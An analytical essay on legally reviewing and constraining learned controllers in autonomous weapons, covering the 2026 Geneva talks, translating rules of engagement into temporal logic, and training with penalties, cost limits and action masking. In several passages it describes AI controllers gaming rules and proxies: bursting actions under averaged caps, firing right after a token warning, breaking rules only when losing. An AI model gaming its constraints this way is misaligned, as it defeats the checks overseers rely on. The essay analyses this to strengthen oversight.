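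A learned controller can change even if its hardware stays the same, and even if its software does, as Lockheed Martin's team learned when it switched graphics processors. When a maintenance crew swaps a processor for an equivalent model, in most cases that shouldn't trigger a legal review, but it should probably trigger a rerun of the tests.

### The talks in Geneva

No treaty settles these questions, and none is close. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols for particular kinds of weapon. In September 2026, after three years of work, the convention's group of experts agreed on a set of elements for a possible instrument.

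According to a United Nations transcript, the chair put on record on the last day that a system fits the group's description of autonomous weapons because of what it can do, whatever its designers intended. That suits learned controllers, whose abilities come partly from training. The agreed elements also cover legal reviews. The day before the chair's statement, Peru had urged the group to keep those provisions, including the one on substantial modifications to existing systems (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026).

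The December draft only recommended reviews, using the word "should". By the last day, judging from a statement by Türkiye, the paragraph on reviews used "must". Türkiye, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, said it read "must" as referring to obligations each state already had. On that reading, a state that had no duty to conduct reviews before September still has none. Türkiye added that accepting the text did not mean accepting it as settled customary law.

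According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the group also removed references to design and development, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, after states including Russia and the United States insisted on changes. A reviewer of a learned controller most needs to ask about those four properties. The scope also shrank from international law as a whole to the law of armed conflict, making it narrower than that of an Article 36 review. Russia told a preparatory meeting the following week that it saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*.

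The review conference met in Geneva in November 2026. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in support of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But the convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, writes that at about two in the morning on 21 November, the last night of bargaining, the draft text would have committed states to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone.

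The conference therefore asked the experts to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". According to the Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞, in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), they have until 2028, and it is up to them to recommend whether the result should be legally binding. Until then, each state will continue to decide for itself whether a discovered tactic or a retrained network needs a review. On Buchan's reading, a state must review a weapon again whenever the state's legal obligations change, even if the weapon has not changed, so a binding protocol would give its parties a good deal of reviewing to do.

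## Turning legal and policy rules into conditions that can be checked

Comparing an old network with a retrained one means running both through thousands of simulated fights, far more than any lawyer can watch, so software has to do most of the checking. The software needs checkable rules, meaning rules precise enough for a program to decide from a record of events whether a controller broke them. Laws and orders are rarely written that way. In *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour*, Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues (2023) note that the Rules of the Air, the British regulations for pilots, run to about 15,000 words, and they judge that translating all of them into formal logic would be impractical. Anyone who wants checkable rules has to choose the sentences that matter most and translate them one at a time.

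### From a sentence to a test

The U.S. Air Force's training rule that aircraft must stay at least 500 feet apart already contains a number, but turning it into a condition that can be checked still requires several decisions.

The limit must apply to a defined quantity. Let d(t) be the distance between two aircraft at time t. Whether d(t) is measured between their centres or their nearest points matters, because an F-16 is almost 50 feet long. How often the simulator records the distance also matters. Suppose two jets approach head-on at a closing speed of 1,000 miles an hour, or about 1,470 feet a second, and pass 420 feet apart. If the log has one entry a second, the nearest entry may fall half a second before the pass, when the jets were still about 845 feet apart, and the log won't show the breach. With ten entries a second, the log overstates the closest distance by at most about 6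 feet.

Because the minimum distance between aircraft is higher in some conditions, the log also has to include the light, the weather, the aircraft types and any waivers. The rule does not cover refuelling or combat, and no program can reliably distinguish a training flight from a real one by the jets' movements, so a person has to enter which it is beforehand. A jet near its minimum permitted altitude may have to dive below it to keep its distance, so somebody has to decide which limit takes priority.

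Pilots and lawyers should make these decisions. If they leave gaps, a programmer will fill them, and will be making policy without necessarily noticing.

### Temporal logic and margins

Temporal logic adds a few operators about time to ordinary logic. G ("globally") means that something holds at every moment from now on, and F ("finally") means that it holds at some moment, now or later. Computer scientists first used linear temporal logic, which treats time as a series of steps, to specify how programs should behave. Signal temporal logic works with measured quantities in continuous time and allows deadlines. In either notation the separation rule becomes

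G(d(t) ≥ 500)

which reads "at all times, the distance is at least 500 feet". To restrict it to training, the translator writes G(training(t) → d(t) ≥ 500), where the arrow means "if, then".

Signal temporal logic also gives the margin by which a rule is met or broken, which researchers call robustness. *Distilling Formal Logic into Neural Spaces* (2026) defines the margin for a single condition as the measured value minus the threshold. For an "always" rule, it is the smallest such value over the period. The margin of the separation rule is therefore the minimum of d(t) − 500. A fight whose closest pass is at 640 feet scores +140, and one whose closest pass is at 420 feet scores −80. When a rule joins two conditions with "and", its margin is the smaller of the two, and with "or" it is the larger. In an example from *Optimizing Demonstrated Robot Manipulation Skills for Temporal Logic Constraints*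 (2022), a robot must avoid a region. One path scores 0.1, and a path that enters the region scores −0.05.

*Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) states as a theorem that a record satisfies the rule if its margin is positive and breaks the rule if its margin is negative. If the margin is exactly zero, the record may do either. For example, two jets exactly 500 feet apart have a margin of zero under both "at least 500 feet" and "more than 500 feet", but they comply only with the first.

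The margin gives a reviewer more information than a pass or fail result. Under a 500-foot minimum, a controller that never comes closer than 505 feet complies, and so does one that never comes closer than 1,100, but only the first is close enough to the limit to need watching. Developers can also use the margin in a training penalty. However, the margin reflects only the worst instant, so a fight with one pass at 420 feet scores −80, the same as a fight with forty such passes. If a rule combines feet with seconds, the margin is the smaller number regardless of unit, so someone has to put the two on a common scale first.

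Many rules require a response to an event. The usual pattern is G(P → F Q), meaning that whenever P happens, Q follows at some point. Without a deadline this is very weak, because a response that comes far too late still satisfies it. By contrast, a strict translation of the Air Force's rule on head-on gun attacks allows no reaction time. It is G((aspect(t) > 135 ∧ d(t) < 9000) → ¬firing(t)), where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". A translator who thinks one second is reasonable would replace ¬firing(t) with F[0,1] ¬firing, and would have to justify the one-second limit to whoever is responsible for the rule.

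### A cap on an average

A rule can be precise and still measure the wrong thing. DeepMind limited how fast AlphaStar could act, because StarCraft's designers built the game around the physical limits of human players. The January 2019 version could take at most 50 actions in five seconds (a rate of 600 a minute), 100 in 15 seconds, 160 in 30 seconds and 300 in a minute. These limits didn't require the actions to be spread evenly, so the program could act slowly for most of a minute and then make 50 precise moves in the five seconds that decided a battle. The limits would also have allowed it to make all 50 in one second.

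Many observers complained that AlphaStar won this way. AI Impacts, in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, considered the complaint mostly correct but the comparison harder than it looks, since counting actions ignores mouse accuracy and treats a move in combat like any other. Human professionals also inflate their counts with redundant clicks. According to an argument discussed in *Did AlphaStar just click faster*, the program picked up this habit from human replays, DeepMind raised the cap so that wasted clicks would not use up the allowance, and the program could then use the larger allowance for useful clicks. The reply there is that wasted clicks can't also be useful, so the more AlphaStar wasted, the less its raw speed helped. Either way, the cap did not separate useful clicks from wasted ones, even though the fairness of the match depended on the useful ones.

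DV Hardware reported that by October 2019 DeepMind had tightened the limit to 22 non-duplicated actions every five seconds, less than half of what the January limit allowed over five seconds. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* reports that the program's peak action rates were substantially below those of humans. The new limit would still permit all 22 actions in one second, but that is a much smaller burst than the January limit permitted.

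An order about weapons can fail in the same way. If it limits an aircraft to an average of six engagements an hour over a day, the aircraft can make all 144 engagements in the first ten minutes and still comply. A limit of six per clock hour is better, but it allows twelve in quick succession, six just before the hour and six just after. To prevent that, the limit has to apply to every 60-minute period, whenever it starts. The order probably also needs a separate limit for every one-minute period.

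### A firing rule, and what it actually checks

Suppose an order allows an uncrewed aircraft to fire only at a target that it has confirmed as hostile, inside its assigned zone, and with no civilians detected within a radius R. In temporal logic:

G(fire(t) → hostile(t) ∧ in_zone(t) ∧ civilians_detected(t, R) = 0)

The aircraft's own sensors and software supply every term to the right of the arrow. For example, hostile(t) might be true whenever a classifier's score exceeds 0.95. If the classifier mistakes a bus for a missile launcher, the aircraft can destroy the bus without breaking the rule, because the formula checks the aircraft's actions only against its own data, which may be wrong.

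The civilian condition is the weakest of the three, because the count can be zero even when people are present, if cloud or a roof hides them or the camera is pointing the wrong way. A controller that never searches for people always satisfies this condition, and training might well produce one if searching slows it down in a fight. A better rule would also require the sensors to have covered the whole circle in the last few seconds, at a resolution that would show a person.

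In a simulator, testers know where the civilians are, so they can write the rule twice, once using the aircraft's detections and once using the true positions. If the aircraft passes the first version but fails the second, its perception is at fault. If it fails the first, it fired even though its own detections showed that the rule prohibited it, which is legally more serious. On a real flight, only the first version can run on board, although investigators may be able to reconstruct the second afterwards.

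In *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, Webster, Cameron and colleagues wrote a program called the Executive, which flies a simulated uncrewed civil aircraft by following plans that a person can read. They wrote 23 requirements in temporal logic, adding an operator, B, to make explicit where a requirement depends on what the program believes. They tested the requirements with a model checker, which is software that explores the possible runs of a program and reports any that break a requirement. It found a fault that the team's simulated flights had missed, in which the Executive failed to delete an old fuel reading and could end up with two. The team assumed throughout that the sensors were accurate.

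The team's translations show how much a rule can change when it is turned into a formula. One British rule tells aircraft approaching head-on to turn right, another makes the commander responsible for taking all possible measures against collisions, and a third forbids flying so close to another aircraft that it creates a danger of collision. The team translated all three into the same formula, which says that if the Executive believes there is an intruder, it will eventually believe that it is in its "emergency avoid" phase. The formula doesn't cover turning right, which is handled by a route planner that the team assumed would work. It also has no deadline, so avoidance that came too late would still satisfy it.

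They also translated a British 500-foot rule, which differs from the Air Force's. The British rule forbids flying within 500 feet of any person, vessel, vehicle or structure without the aviation authority's written permission. It is a low-flying rule, but the team assumed that 500 feet was also a safe distance between aircraft. Their first formula requires avoidance after a 500-foot alert, except on the ground and during take-off and landing. The sentence they quote does not contain those exceptions, and the formula leaves out the sentence's exception for written permission.

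Their second version is G ¬B(separation unsafe), where "separation unsafe" means a distance below 500 feet. To test it, they needed a model with real distances. They checked a head-on encounter with one intruder for every sensor range from 16,700 to 20,000 feet, in steps of one metre, and the rule held. But their model put the closest distance at 1,129 feet, while a more detailed flight simulator gave 820, partly because the modelled aircraft turned instantly. When they added a realistic turn rate, the model's closest distance fell to 929 feet. The original error of 309 feet didn't affect the result because the aircraft stayed well over 500 feet apart in the simulator too. But if a fighter's learned tactic brought it to 510 feet in the model, an error a tenth as large would hide a breach.

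### Checking a plan, with its exceptions and conflicts

Software can check a mission plan against some rules before the mission begins. *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2022) describes a system from the Naval Postgraduate School that represents a mission as a chart of goals. Each goal can have exits for success, final failure, and a "constraint", which applies when the vehicle recognises that continuing would break an ethical limit or an order. The researchers translate the chart into an ontology, a formal vocabulary that logic software can reason with. The ontology records which goals each vehicle can carry out and which impending violations it can identify. The software can then prove that the vehicles are capable of the mission and that no path through the plan lets a vehicle ignore a constraint. A constraint can,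 for example, force the vehicle to consult a human commander before it uses lethal force.

The model does not include the conditions that indicate an imminent violation. Brutzman and colleagues assume that a robot can interpret its surroundings well enough to recognise one. For the firing rule, their method could prove that the plan sends the aircraft back to its commander whenever it identifies civilians, but somebody has simply entered the claim that it can identify them. Another problem is that the ontology language treats unstated facts as unknown, not false, and sometimes treats two entries as the same thing. The researchers are looking at a different tool to avoid this.

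Exceptions are awkward to express in temporal logic, and the formulas soon become unreadable. Sogokon and colleagues give the example of a rule that a lift called to a floor may arrive there at most twice before opening its doors. The formula for this rule is notoriously long, and few lawyers could confirm that it is correct. *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) offers a language closer to English, called SLEEC after the initials of those five kinds of requirement. It was developed with lawyers, ethicists, sociologists and psychologists, who strongly preferred it to ordinary if-then-else statements.

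A SLEEC rule has the form "when this happens, then do that", followed by any number of "unless" clauses, each of which overrides what came before. For example, when a firefighting drone's camera starts, the drone must sound an alarm, unless a person is nearby, in which case it must fly home, because a loud alarm at close range is antisocial. But if the temperature is above 35°C, it doesn't have to do either, because there is probably a fire. The word "within" sets a deadline, and "otherwise" introduces what the drone must do if it misses the deadline. The firing rule fits this pattern well and has a safe default when written this way: when the controller requests permission to fire, then hold fire, unless all three conditions are true.

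The tool then looks for conflicts and redundant rules. Suppose one military order requires a radio warning at least 30 seconds before firing, and another requires returning fire within ten seconds of any attack. Each is sensible, but an aircraft under attack can't obey both, and it is better to discover this before the aircraft is deployed. Finally, the tool compares the rules with a model of the machine's design. This step works poorly for a learned controller because training doesn't produce such a model, but the search for conflicts works however the controller was made.

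Once a conflict is found, the rules still need an order of priority. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) uses a strict ranking, so a planner that can't satisfy every rule breaks the least important ones first. It compares plans by how much they violate the most important rule, and uses lower rules only to break ties. If a jet on a training flight can avoid an airliner only by passing within 500 feet of its opponent, it should avoid the airliner and, among the paths that do so, take the one that stays farthest from the opponent.

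The law of armed conflict doesn't belong in a ranking like that, because an armed force may not choose an unlawful attack on the grounds that it violates the rule of distinction the least. It rarely has to make such a choice, since the main legal rules on attacks are prohibitions, and an aircraft that holds its fire satisfies all of them. The law can therefore serve as a filter that removes unlawful plans, and a ranking of national policy, orders and training rules can then be applied to the plans that remain.

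### Rules of engagement for language models, and as legal clauses

Two proposals from 2026 apply these ideas to rules of engagement, in nearly opposite ways. *A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) leaves the rules in English and gives them to a language model that directs drones and ground robots at a simulated checkpoint with four gates. The rules include ten rules of engagement, six marked "critical" and four "high", plus ten rules on workflow and ten on what each machine can do. For every command, a search program picks the three rules whose wording is most similar to it and passes them to the model. The same model, with a different prompt, then judges the resulting plan.

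The team tried four small open models on ten commands. Gemma-2B succeeded on all ten, with an average response time of 4.17 seconds. LLaMA-3.1-8B succeeded on eight according to the judge, but only seven under a strict reading of the rules. Qwen-2.5-7B did worst. Ten commands in a simulator are enough to show that the parts work together, but not to estimate how often such a system would break a rule.

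Some of the thirty rules can already be checked. For example, "at least one asset at each gate at all times" requires only a count. The team tested that rule with a command to send everything to the east gate at once, and some models followed it, leaving other gates uncovered. The first rule of engagement is harder to check because it forbids lethal force "unless hostile intent is confirmed by sensor evidence", and nobody has defined what confirms it. The answer therefore depends on how the model interprets the phrase, and a model that misinterprets it while planning may do so again while judging. The search step can also leave out a relevant rule. In the team's own example, an unknown vehicle approaches a gate, and the three rules given to the model do not include the one on lethal force.

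*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes an Autonomy Under Law Architecture, in which officers would write rules of engagement and mission plans as legal instruments. They would pair some paragraphs of ordinary text with a short, fixed clause that software can run. The software would check each proposed action against the clauses before the machine acts. The same clause with the same input always gives the same verdict, so an investigator can rerun a check later.

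The clause doesn't have to mean the same as the text beside it. In one example, the text requires a software agent to act "as a good agent", and the clause requires it to call home five times a day to ask how many cinema tickets to buy. The clause fixes one piece of conduct without defining a good agent. The broad standard stays in words, and a person, or a language model chosen in advance, assesses whether it has been met. This avoids the hopeless task of writing "reasonable" as code, but an aircraft could comply with every clause in its rules of engagement and still violate the text beside them.

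So far this is a design, and its military example is a fictional search-and-rescue drone in the mountains. The drone carries four clauses on a chip so that they still work when the radio link drops. Blycha and colleagues leave lethal weapons to a later paper and have not yet published the results of their simulations. They leave judgements of distinction and proportionality to the commander and the legal officer.

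### What translates, and how well

Rules about distance, place and time translate well into checkable conditions because instruments can measure these things and people mostly agree on what the words mean. A zone becomes a polygon with an upper and lower altitude, and an order that expires at 18:00 becomes a comparison with a clock. Measurements still contain errors, for example when an enemy jams satellite navigation, but engineers can estimate them and add a buffer.

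Rules that depend on what other people intend can be checked only through a proxy, something measurable that tends to accompany the intent. For hostile intent, a proxy might be that an aircraft is flying towards a ship and doesn't answer warnings. In July 1988 Iran Air Flight 655 did both, and the American cruiser Vincennes shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Surrender is just as difficult to check. Raised hands or a white flag are reasonable signs on the ground, if they are visible to the camera, but aircraft in flight have no generally agreed signal for surrender. A pilot descending by parachute is easier to recognise, but software that looks for a parachute may miss a pilot whose parachute hasn't opened.

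A proxy can also change a rule's purpose. Sogokon and colleagues describe how the company Mobileye turned the duty of "reasonable care" on the road into five rules for self-driving cars, such as not hitting anyone from behind. Critics objected that the rules focus on whether the car is to blame for an accident, when the purpose is to avoid accidents. Learned controllers add another danger, because training favours whatever behaviour satisfies the proxy most easily. If a warning counts as given once the radio transmits, the controller may learn to transmit and fire in the same second.

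Proportionality needs human judgement. A program can estimate how many civilians an attack is likely to kill, but that harm and the attack's military advantage have no common unit. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) discusses a numerical stand-in from American doctrine, the non-combatant casualty value, which is the number of expected civilian casualties above which a strike needs higher-level approval. Software can easily check whether a strike exceeds this number, which helps decide who has to judge proportionality. The number can't replace that judgement because it doesn't reflect how important the target is, so an attack that stays below it may still be disproportionate if the target hardly matters.

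The duty to choose means that keep civilian harm low is also hard to check, because compliance depends on what else the attacker could have done, and a record of one attack doesn't contain the alternatives. Computer scientists call this kind of requirement a hyperproperty, because checking it means comparing several possible histories. Sogokon and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to take the shortest route. Testers can look for better options by rerunning the same attack in a simulator with a smaller weapon or a later shot, but a person still has to decide which options were feasible.

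### How much to encode

Blycha and colleagues argue for encoding many of the legal and policy rules, because a machine acts faster than a commander can intervene. The commander's decisions therefore have to be in the machine beforehand, in a form it can apply. Translating the rules also exposes ambiguities while there is still time to ask what an order means, and this benefit doesn't depend on their architecture. The case for encoding is stronger for learned controllers, which haven't been taught the rules as a pilot has, because a rule that nobody encodes will have no effect on an automated search through a million fights.

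The objection is that drafters will encode what is easy, such as distances and zones, and that commanders under pressure will start to treat a passed check as legal clearance, neglecting the rules that were not encoded. Experience with civilian law gives this some support. Programmers have been translating statutes since at least 1986, when Sergot and Kowalski wrote the British Nationality Act 1981 as a logic program. Forty years later, according to Blycha and colleagues, most such work is still at the pilot stage and concentrates on prescriptive rules, such as tax calculations and eligibility for benefits. Targeting law is much closer to standards that require judgment, such as "reasonable care", than to these rules.

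The objection holds when the rules are used to permit an aircraft to fire, but it is much weaker when they are used to search for possible violations. A crude proxy for surrender works well for picking out fights that a lawyer should review, even though it is a terrible basis for deciding that an aircraft may shoot. If the controller fired with a simulated civilian inside the radius in 300 fights out of a million, a legal team can read all 300. Some will turn out to be lawful. The team should also read a random sample of the fights that passed, because that is where the mistakes in translating the rules into conditions will be.

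## Training a system to stay within the rules

Once a rule is precise enough for software to check, developers can apply it during training as well as after it. They can subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the controller breaks the rule, limit the average number of breaches, remove forbidden actions, or start from human behaviour and keep the controller close to it.

### Penalties

Rewards for simulated air combat already contain penalties. *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (2026) uses a main term of +1,000 for a victory and −1,000 for a defeat, and adds a penalty when a missile is approaching, to teach evasion. Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, subtract 2 for destroying a friendly aircraft and 5 for leaving the combat area. At those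 values, an aircraft that shoots down two enemies and then leaves the area still ends with a negative score. *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) subtracts 0.1 for every shot and rewards a kill more the further the attacker is behind the enemy, which discourages head-on attacks without forbidding them.

A penalty deters a breach only if the average penalty is larger than the benefit of the breach. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, and a forbidden head-on pass raises a controller's chance of winning from 0.70 to 0.85. With a penalty of 0.10, a fight that includes the pass is worth 0.85 − 0.10 = 0.75 on average, which is still more than 0.70, so training will favour the pass. A penalty of 0.20 lowers the value to 0.65 and deters it. But if the simulator detects only half the violations, the average penalty falls to 0.10,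 and a fight that includes the pass is worth 0.75 again.

In general, a penalty P deters a breach only if

q × P > G

where q is the share of breaches that the simulator detects and G is the gain in the chance of winning. With half the breaches detected, P has to be more than 0.30.

G also varies from fight to fight. A controller in a bad position might have a 0.20 chance of winning without the pass and 0.60 with it. The gain is then 0.40, so a penalty of 0.20 won't deter the pass even with perfect detection. Training can therefore produce a controller that keeps its distance in ordinary fights and breaks the rule when it is losing. To deter the pass in every situation, the expected penalty has to exceed the full value of a win, so the penalty must be more than 1 with perfect detection and more than 2 if the simulator misses half the breaches.

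The penalty's effect also depends on how the simulator applies it. If the simulator applies it only once per fight, every pass inside the limit after the first goes unpenalized. If the penalty grows with the distance inside the limit, a pass at 490 feet brings almost no penalty. If the simulator ends the fight when the target is destroyed, a controller that destroys it at 600 feet is never penalized for the near-collision that would have followed.

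A penalty also covers only behaviour that its designers anticipated. The reward in *DRG-MAPPO* (2026), a program for teams of fighters, includes a fixed penalty for leaving the operational zone. The aircraft learned to concentrate their fire on a single target, although the reward has no term for this. That tactic is probably harmless, but a harmful one could emerge in the same way.

### Limits on expected cost

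Instead of guessing the right penalty, developers can set a limit on breaches and let the training software find the price. The standard framework is the constrained Markov decision process, which keeps a separate account of costs alongside the reward. The task is to find the policy that maximises

E[Σ γ^t · r_t], subject to E[Σ γ^t · c_t] ≤ d

where c_t is the cost at step t (say, 1 for a breach and 0 otherwise) and d is the permitted total. A common way to solve this is to train on the reward minus λ times the cost, and to adjust the multiplier λ after each round:

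λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − d))

Here C is the average cost in the latest round and η sets the size of the adjustment. The penalty for a breach, λ, rises when the controller breaks the rule more often than allowed and falls when it does so less often. In the example of the head-on pass, λ would hover around 0.15, the point at which the pass stops being worthwhile.

*World Models as Adversaries* (2026) applies this method to a self-driving program that practises against simulated attackers. Without it, the program could escape an attacker by driving off the road. Each traffic rule has its own permitted violation rate, and training puts the most weight on the rule the program is breaking most.

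A limit of 0.01 breaches per engagement, however, still allows ten breaches in a thousand engagements. A controller that maximises reward within that limit will break the rule where doing so increases reward most, so the breaches won't be random.

A controller can also meet the average limit while breaking a rule every time one kind of situation arises. If an airliner appears in one simulated fight in a hundred, a controller that fires dangerously close to it every time still meets the limit of 0.01. Discounting loosens the limit further. At ten steps a second with γ = 0.999, a breach one minute into the fight counts as 0.55 of a breach, so if breaches come that late, the same limit allows about 18 per thousand fights.

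If d is set to zero, the multiplier can never fall and rises after every round that contains a breach, so the method becomes a penalty that keeps growing. Even then, a round without breaches shows only that none occurred in the fights the software ran. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, distinguishes limits on an expected quantity, limits on a probability, and limits that must hold in every state. The ban on attacking civilians belongs in the last group.

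An allowance makes sense for things like fuel or the number of radio messages. It is harder to justify for honest mistakes in identifying targets, even though no sensor is perfect and the law doesn't demand perfection, because the cost account records an attack on a misidentified airliner the same way as an attack on one the controller had correctly identified.

### Removing forbidden actions

Developers can also make a forbidden action unavailable. If the controller chooses from a list, the software sets the probability of each forbidden action to zero and scales up the rest, which engineers call action masking. With m(s, a) equal to 1 for a permitted action and 0 for a forbidden one, the new probabilities are

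π′(a|s) = m(s, a)π(a|s) / Σ_b m(s, b)π(b|s)

For continuous controls such as a throttle, the software can substitute the nearest permitted command.

Masking works best when the rule concerns a single action, such as firing. The mask can remove that action whenever the aircraft's own data show that a condition for firing is not met.

The 500-foot rule is harder to enforce, because no single command amounts to "come within 500 feet". Two jets closing head-on at 1,470 feet a second cover the last 735 feet before the limit in half a second, and even an instant 9g turn moves a jet only about 36 feet sideways in that time. The mask has to act while an escape is still possible, which means roughly 2,700 feet away if the jets are on an exact collision course and only one turns. The simulated gun in the AlphaDogfight Trials had a range of 3,000 feet, so the mask would leave less than a fifth of a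 second for a straight head-on shot, at the range where the gun did least damage. Enforcing the separation rule this way would practically eliminate Heron's tactic.

Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, build a look-ahead restriction. They first train a backup policy that returns the vehicle to a safe condition. They then train the main policy with a layer on its output that changes any command that would leave the backup policy unable to do so.

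They compared this with penalties and cost limits on two simulated tasks in which following the assigned route exactly means breaking the rule. In one, a wheeled vehicle's route swings 2.5 metres to each side, but the vehicle must stay within 1.8 metres of the centre. In the other, a drone's route is a vertical loop that reaches a height of 3.5 metres, but the drone may not fly above 3 metres. The team trained each method ten times from different random starts and tested every resulting controller in 1,000 runs.

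| Method | Vehicle: runs without a breach | Vehicle: typical sideways error | Drone: runs without a breach | Drone: typical position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low penalty | 1.8% | 0.53 m | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| High penalty | 100% | 1.11 m | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| Cost limit with multiplier | 30.0% | 0.52 m | 58.6% | 1.94 m |
| Cost limit with restricted updates (CPO) | 64.2% | 2.51 m | 70.0% | 10.62 m |
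| Restricted commands | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |

The high penalty kept the vehicle within its limits but doubled its error compared with the low penalty, because the vehicle stayed well away from the boundary. The cost limits did surprisingly badly. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) is designed to keep every update of the policy within the cost limit, but an error of more than 10 metres on a loop with a radius of 1.5 metres suggests that many of the drones trained this way never learned the loop. The restricted commands gave the best result on the drone and also halved the error compared with the high penalty.

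However, the main policy had not learned the rule. When the team removed the layer from the trained drone controller, the share of safe runs fell to 0%. A reviewer must therefore treat the network and the layer as one system, and an armed force that installs the network without it has a controller that breaks the rule every time. Adding the layer only after training also gave 100% safe runs, but with 41–45% worse tracking. (Using such layers as shields in operation raises further problems.)

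The guarantee in these experiments also depends on knowing exactly how the vehicle will move, and the experiments did not include an opponent. In a dogfight the other pilot can also close the distance, so a mask on one aircraft cannot guarantee 500 feet of separation.

Breaking a rule can also raise a system's score. In *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a standard algorithm without constraints learned to fly a quadrotor and play a simple version of air hockey, but its final policies still violated the limits and scored higher because of it. A method that built the limits into the available actions stayed safe throughout training, with similar final performance. In a harder version of air hockey with a robot arm, the standard algorithm couldn't learn the task without information about the constraints. So a restriction can sometimes help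 learning by ruling out a lot of useless behaviour.

Somebody still has to decide which rules to enforce so strictly. *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (2026) has eleven limits, six of them soft. The hard limits describe physical failure, and breaking one ends the simulated flight. The program may recover from breaking a soft limit, and the reward deals with some of those breaches. This division is natural for an engineer, but a jet that passes 400 feet from another or destroys a bus has suffered no physical failure. Legal rules could easily end up among the soft limits unless a lawyer asks for something else.

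### Staying close to human behaviour

A controller can also pick up restraint from people if developers start it from recorded human decisions and charge it for moving away from them, as DeepMind did with AlphaStar. The usual objective is

E[reward] − β · KL(π‖h)

where h is the human pattern and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy π has moved from it. The weight β determines how much that restrains the controller.

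Suppose human pilots make the forbidden pass in one merge out of a thousand, and the pass raises their chance of winning by 0.15. For a single choice, this objective multiplies the pilots' odds of making the pass by e^(0.15/β). With β = 0.05, the odds rise about twentyfold, and the trained controller makes the pass in roughly 2% of merges. With β = 0.01, the odds rise by a factor of more than three million, and the controller makes the pass almost every time. Starting from careful pilots therefore doesn't prevent the forbidden pass if the developers weight the reward heavily enough.

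Training a controller on records of human exercises has its own problems. American pilots practise under the 500-foot rule, so a controller that copies their exercises may keep that distance in war, where the rule doesn't apply. The exercises also include no real civilians and no enemy pilots descending under parachutes, so the controller can't learn from them how to act in the situations that most concern a lawyer.

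Air combat researchers seem to use imitation mainly to speed up learning. *An Imitative Reinforcement Learning Framework for Autonomous Dogfight* (2024) combines expert examples with trial and error and reports success rates of up to 100%. Success means completing the combat task, so these rates are weak evidence that the system follows rules.

Developers can combine these methods. *Hallucination-Aware Generative Pretrained Transformer for Cooperative Aerial Mobility Control* (2025) describes a drone controller that replaces any action that would break a battery limit or enter a no-fly zone. The method also penalises the controller for violations and for departing from the actions that a language model proposes. The company EpiSci combined learning with hand-written rules in an artificial opponent for pilot training, and limited it to behaviour useful for beginners. "It wasn't kill-at-any-cost,"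 its vice-president Chris Gentile told The Batch in *Phantom Menace*, adding that the opponent could still react to the human pilot's tactics and errors.

### What self-play adds

When a controller trains against copies of itself, the gain from breaking a rule changes as the opponents improve. If the opponents learn to counter its lawful attacks, its chance of winning without the forbidden pass might fall from 0.70 to 0.60, while its chance with the pass stays at 0.85. The gain from the pass then rises from 0.15 to 0.25, so a penalty of 0.20 no longer deters it. Unlike a fixed penalty, a multiplier can adjust to this change.

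Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measured how competition affects safety in drone racing. They trained some drones alone, purely for speed, and others in a league against their own earlier versions and 20 fixed rivals. In simulated races with up to eight drones, the league-trained drones crashed 23.30% of the time on average, compared with 77.99% for those trained alone. In a separate set of 64,000 four-drone races, the league-trained drones were only 0.03 seconds a lap slower.

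Geles and colleagues conclude that training of this kind can make systems safe without explicit safety constraints. That is plausible for crashes, because a drone that crashes is out of the race. Their reward also included an adjustable term for proximity to other drones. But following the 500-foot rule in a dogfight reduces wins, and the racing results are less encouraging for such rules. The reckless drones still took the largest share of first places, so a developer who rewarded only first place might well have ended up with reckless drones.

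Partners that train together can also develop habits that work only with each other. When Geles and colleagues trained four drones together, the drones settled on complementary routes and almost never collided. But when each policy raced against copies of itself, the drones completed only about 60% of the race on average. The two sides of a simulated war could likewise develop behaviour that no real enemy shows, and the controller's good record on a rule may depend on that behaviour. Asher, Basak and colleagues (2022), in a survey for the US Army Research Laboratory, warned that current algorithms do not generalise to goals, capabilities or teams that they didn't encounter in training.

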